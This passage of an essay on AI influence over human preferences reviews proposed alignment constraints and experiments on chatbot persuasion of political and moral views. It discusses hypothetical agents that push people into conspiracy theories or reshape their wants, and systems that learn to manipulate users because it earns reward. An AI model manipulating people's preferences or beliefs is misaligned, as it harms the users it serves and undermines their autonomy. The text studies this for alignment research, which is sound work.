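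Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, we may have reason to ask whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a system that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but less so for an AI personal trainer.

### Asking whether people are glad afterwards

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to several constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when they look back at the end on what happened. In symbols, D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where D is the person's dissatisfaction, τ is the trajectory, θ_T is their final preference state and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.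 D is high if the person would then prefer some other course that was readily available.

Scoring by final preferences made it worth converting Bob in a single step. Reflective endorsement is a constraint, not a quantity to maximise, so it neither rewards converting him nor prevents it. After five steps of conspiracy theories, Bob thinks the system did the best thing it could have done, and he would have thought the same if it had left him alone. Both policies satisfy the constraint, so the choice between them depends on the estimate of his wellbeing. That estimate includes how well his preferences are satisfied, so it could favour converting him.

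Derek's case has the opposite problem. If the assistant pushes him into poetry, he will wish it hadn't. If it leaves him alone, he will keep his ambition and wish it had pushed him. With a low enough tolerance for dissatisfaction, neither course is allowed. If we raise the tolerance, we need to compare how strong his regret would be in each of the two lives, as in Bykvist's marriage case.

Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints is that a system should not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. This protects Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but it doesn't protect Ben from an agent that teaches him to love graveyards, or Paul from one that steers him into banking, because neither man has to believe anything false.

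Another constraint limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline policy. This would protect Ben and Paul, but somebody has to choose the limit and the baseline. If the limit is zero and the baseline is doing nothing, the system must be cautious in much the same way as under the constrained real-time objective. A looser limit might let the system reverse Ben's mild preference for the playground, and that reversal was enough to change the timeless verdict on the plot. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline might be a human tutor. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences are already harmful, as in addiction.

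A person's later endorsement of a change to their preferences is useful evidence that the change did them good, but it can't be the only test, because the change may have produced the endorsement. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that it is, and they present their constraints as one possible set that involves moral choices.

### Moral judgements that change without any persuasion

To limit an AI system's influence on someone's preferences, we need to know how those preferences would have changed anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many years of life each patient would gain, how many dependent children they had and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of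 which appeared twice in every session. Participants completed up to five sessions over as long as two weeks.

The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. They compared the most and least stable people, judged by both their answers and how they seemed to weigh the features. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group with one common method, and 5 points higher with a language model trained on everyone's answers together. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew as more time passed after training.

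It is hard to say which answers an AI system should follow. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't settle this from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

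This is a practical difficulty for the time-relative rule. If someone favours one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday because they weren't paying attention, an agent that treats Tuesday's answer as a new preference doesn't serve them any better. Averaging the answers would reduce the noise but also dilute any real change of mind. The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions over a couple of weeks, so the study provides little evidence about how people's values change over decades, as Fernando's do.

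### How far chatbots change people's views

Hal Finney guessed, in the discussion of Wei Dai's post, that there are strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people. Recent experiments suggest that these limits depend a great deal on whether people join a conversation that is openly about the issue.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

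| Type of persuasion | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a two-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the open conversation.

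In text conversations, AI systems are more persuasive than any humans that researchers have tested them against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in experiments with 19,145 people.

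David Rand, a senior author of two earlier sets of experiments with partisan chatbots, told AFP that about half of the chatbots' effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

These studies concern political opinions, but a smaller one looked at moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then had a chatbot argue for a more lenient or a stricter view. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral topics, which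 suggests they didn't notice its influence. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out.

The evidence on whether AI can change people's behaviour is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how people chose to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. That experiment had 572 participants, and the AI's role was to advise them, not to raise money. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, although any political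 campaign could use it.

So far, Finney seems to be right about covert persuasion and wrong about open argument. But in most of these experiments researchers told the AI what to argue for, whereas Carroll and colleagues worry about systems that learn to change people because it earns more reward. None of the experiments followed people for years, though an assistant might work with someone for that long. An agent that adds up the preferences of a whole population may also need only a small effect to change the outcome. In a town of 10,000 adults, a shift of one percentage point is 100 people, which could decide whether a plot of land becomes a graveyard or a playground.
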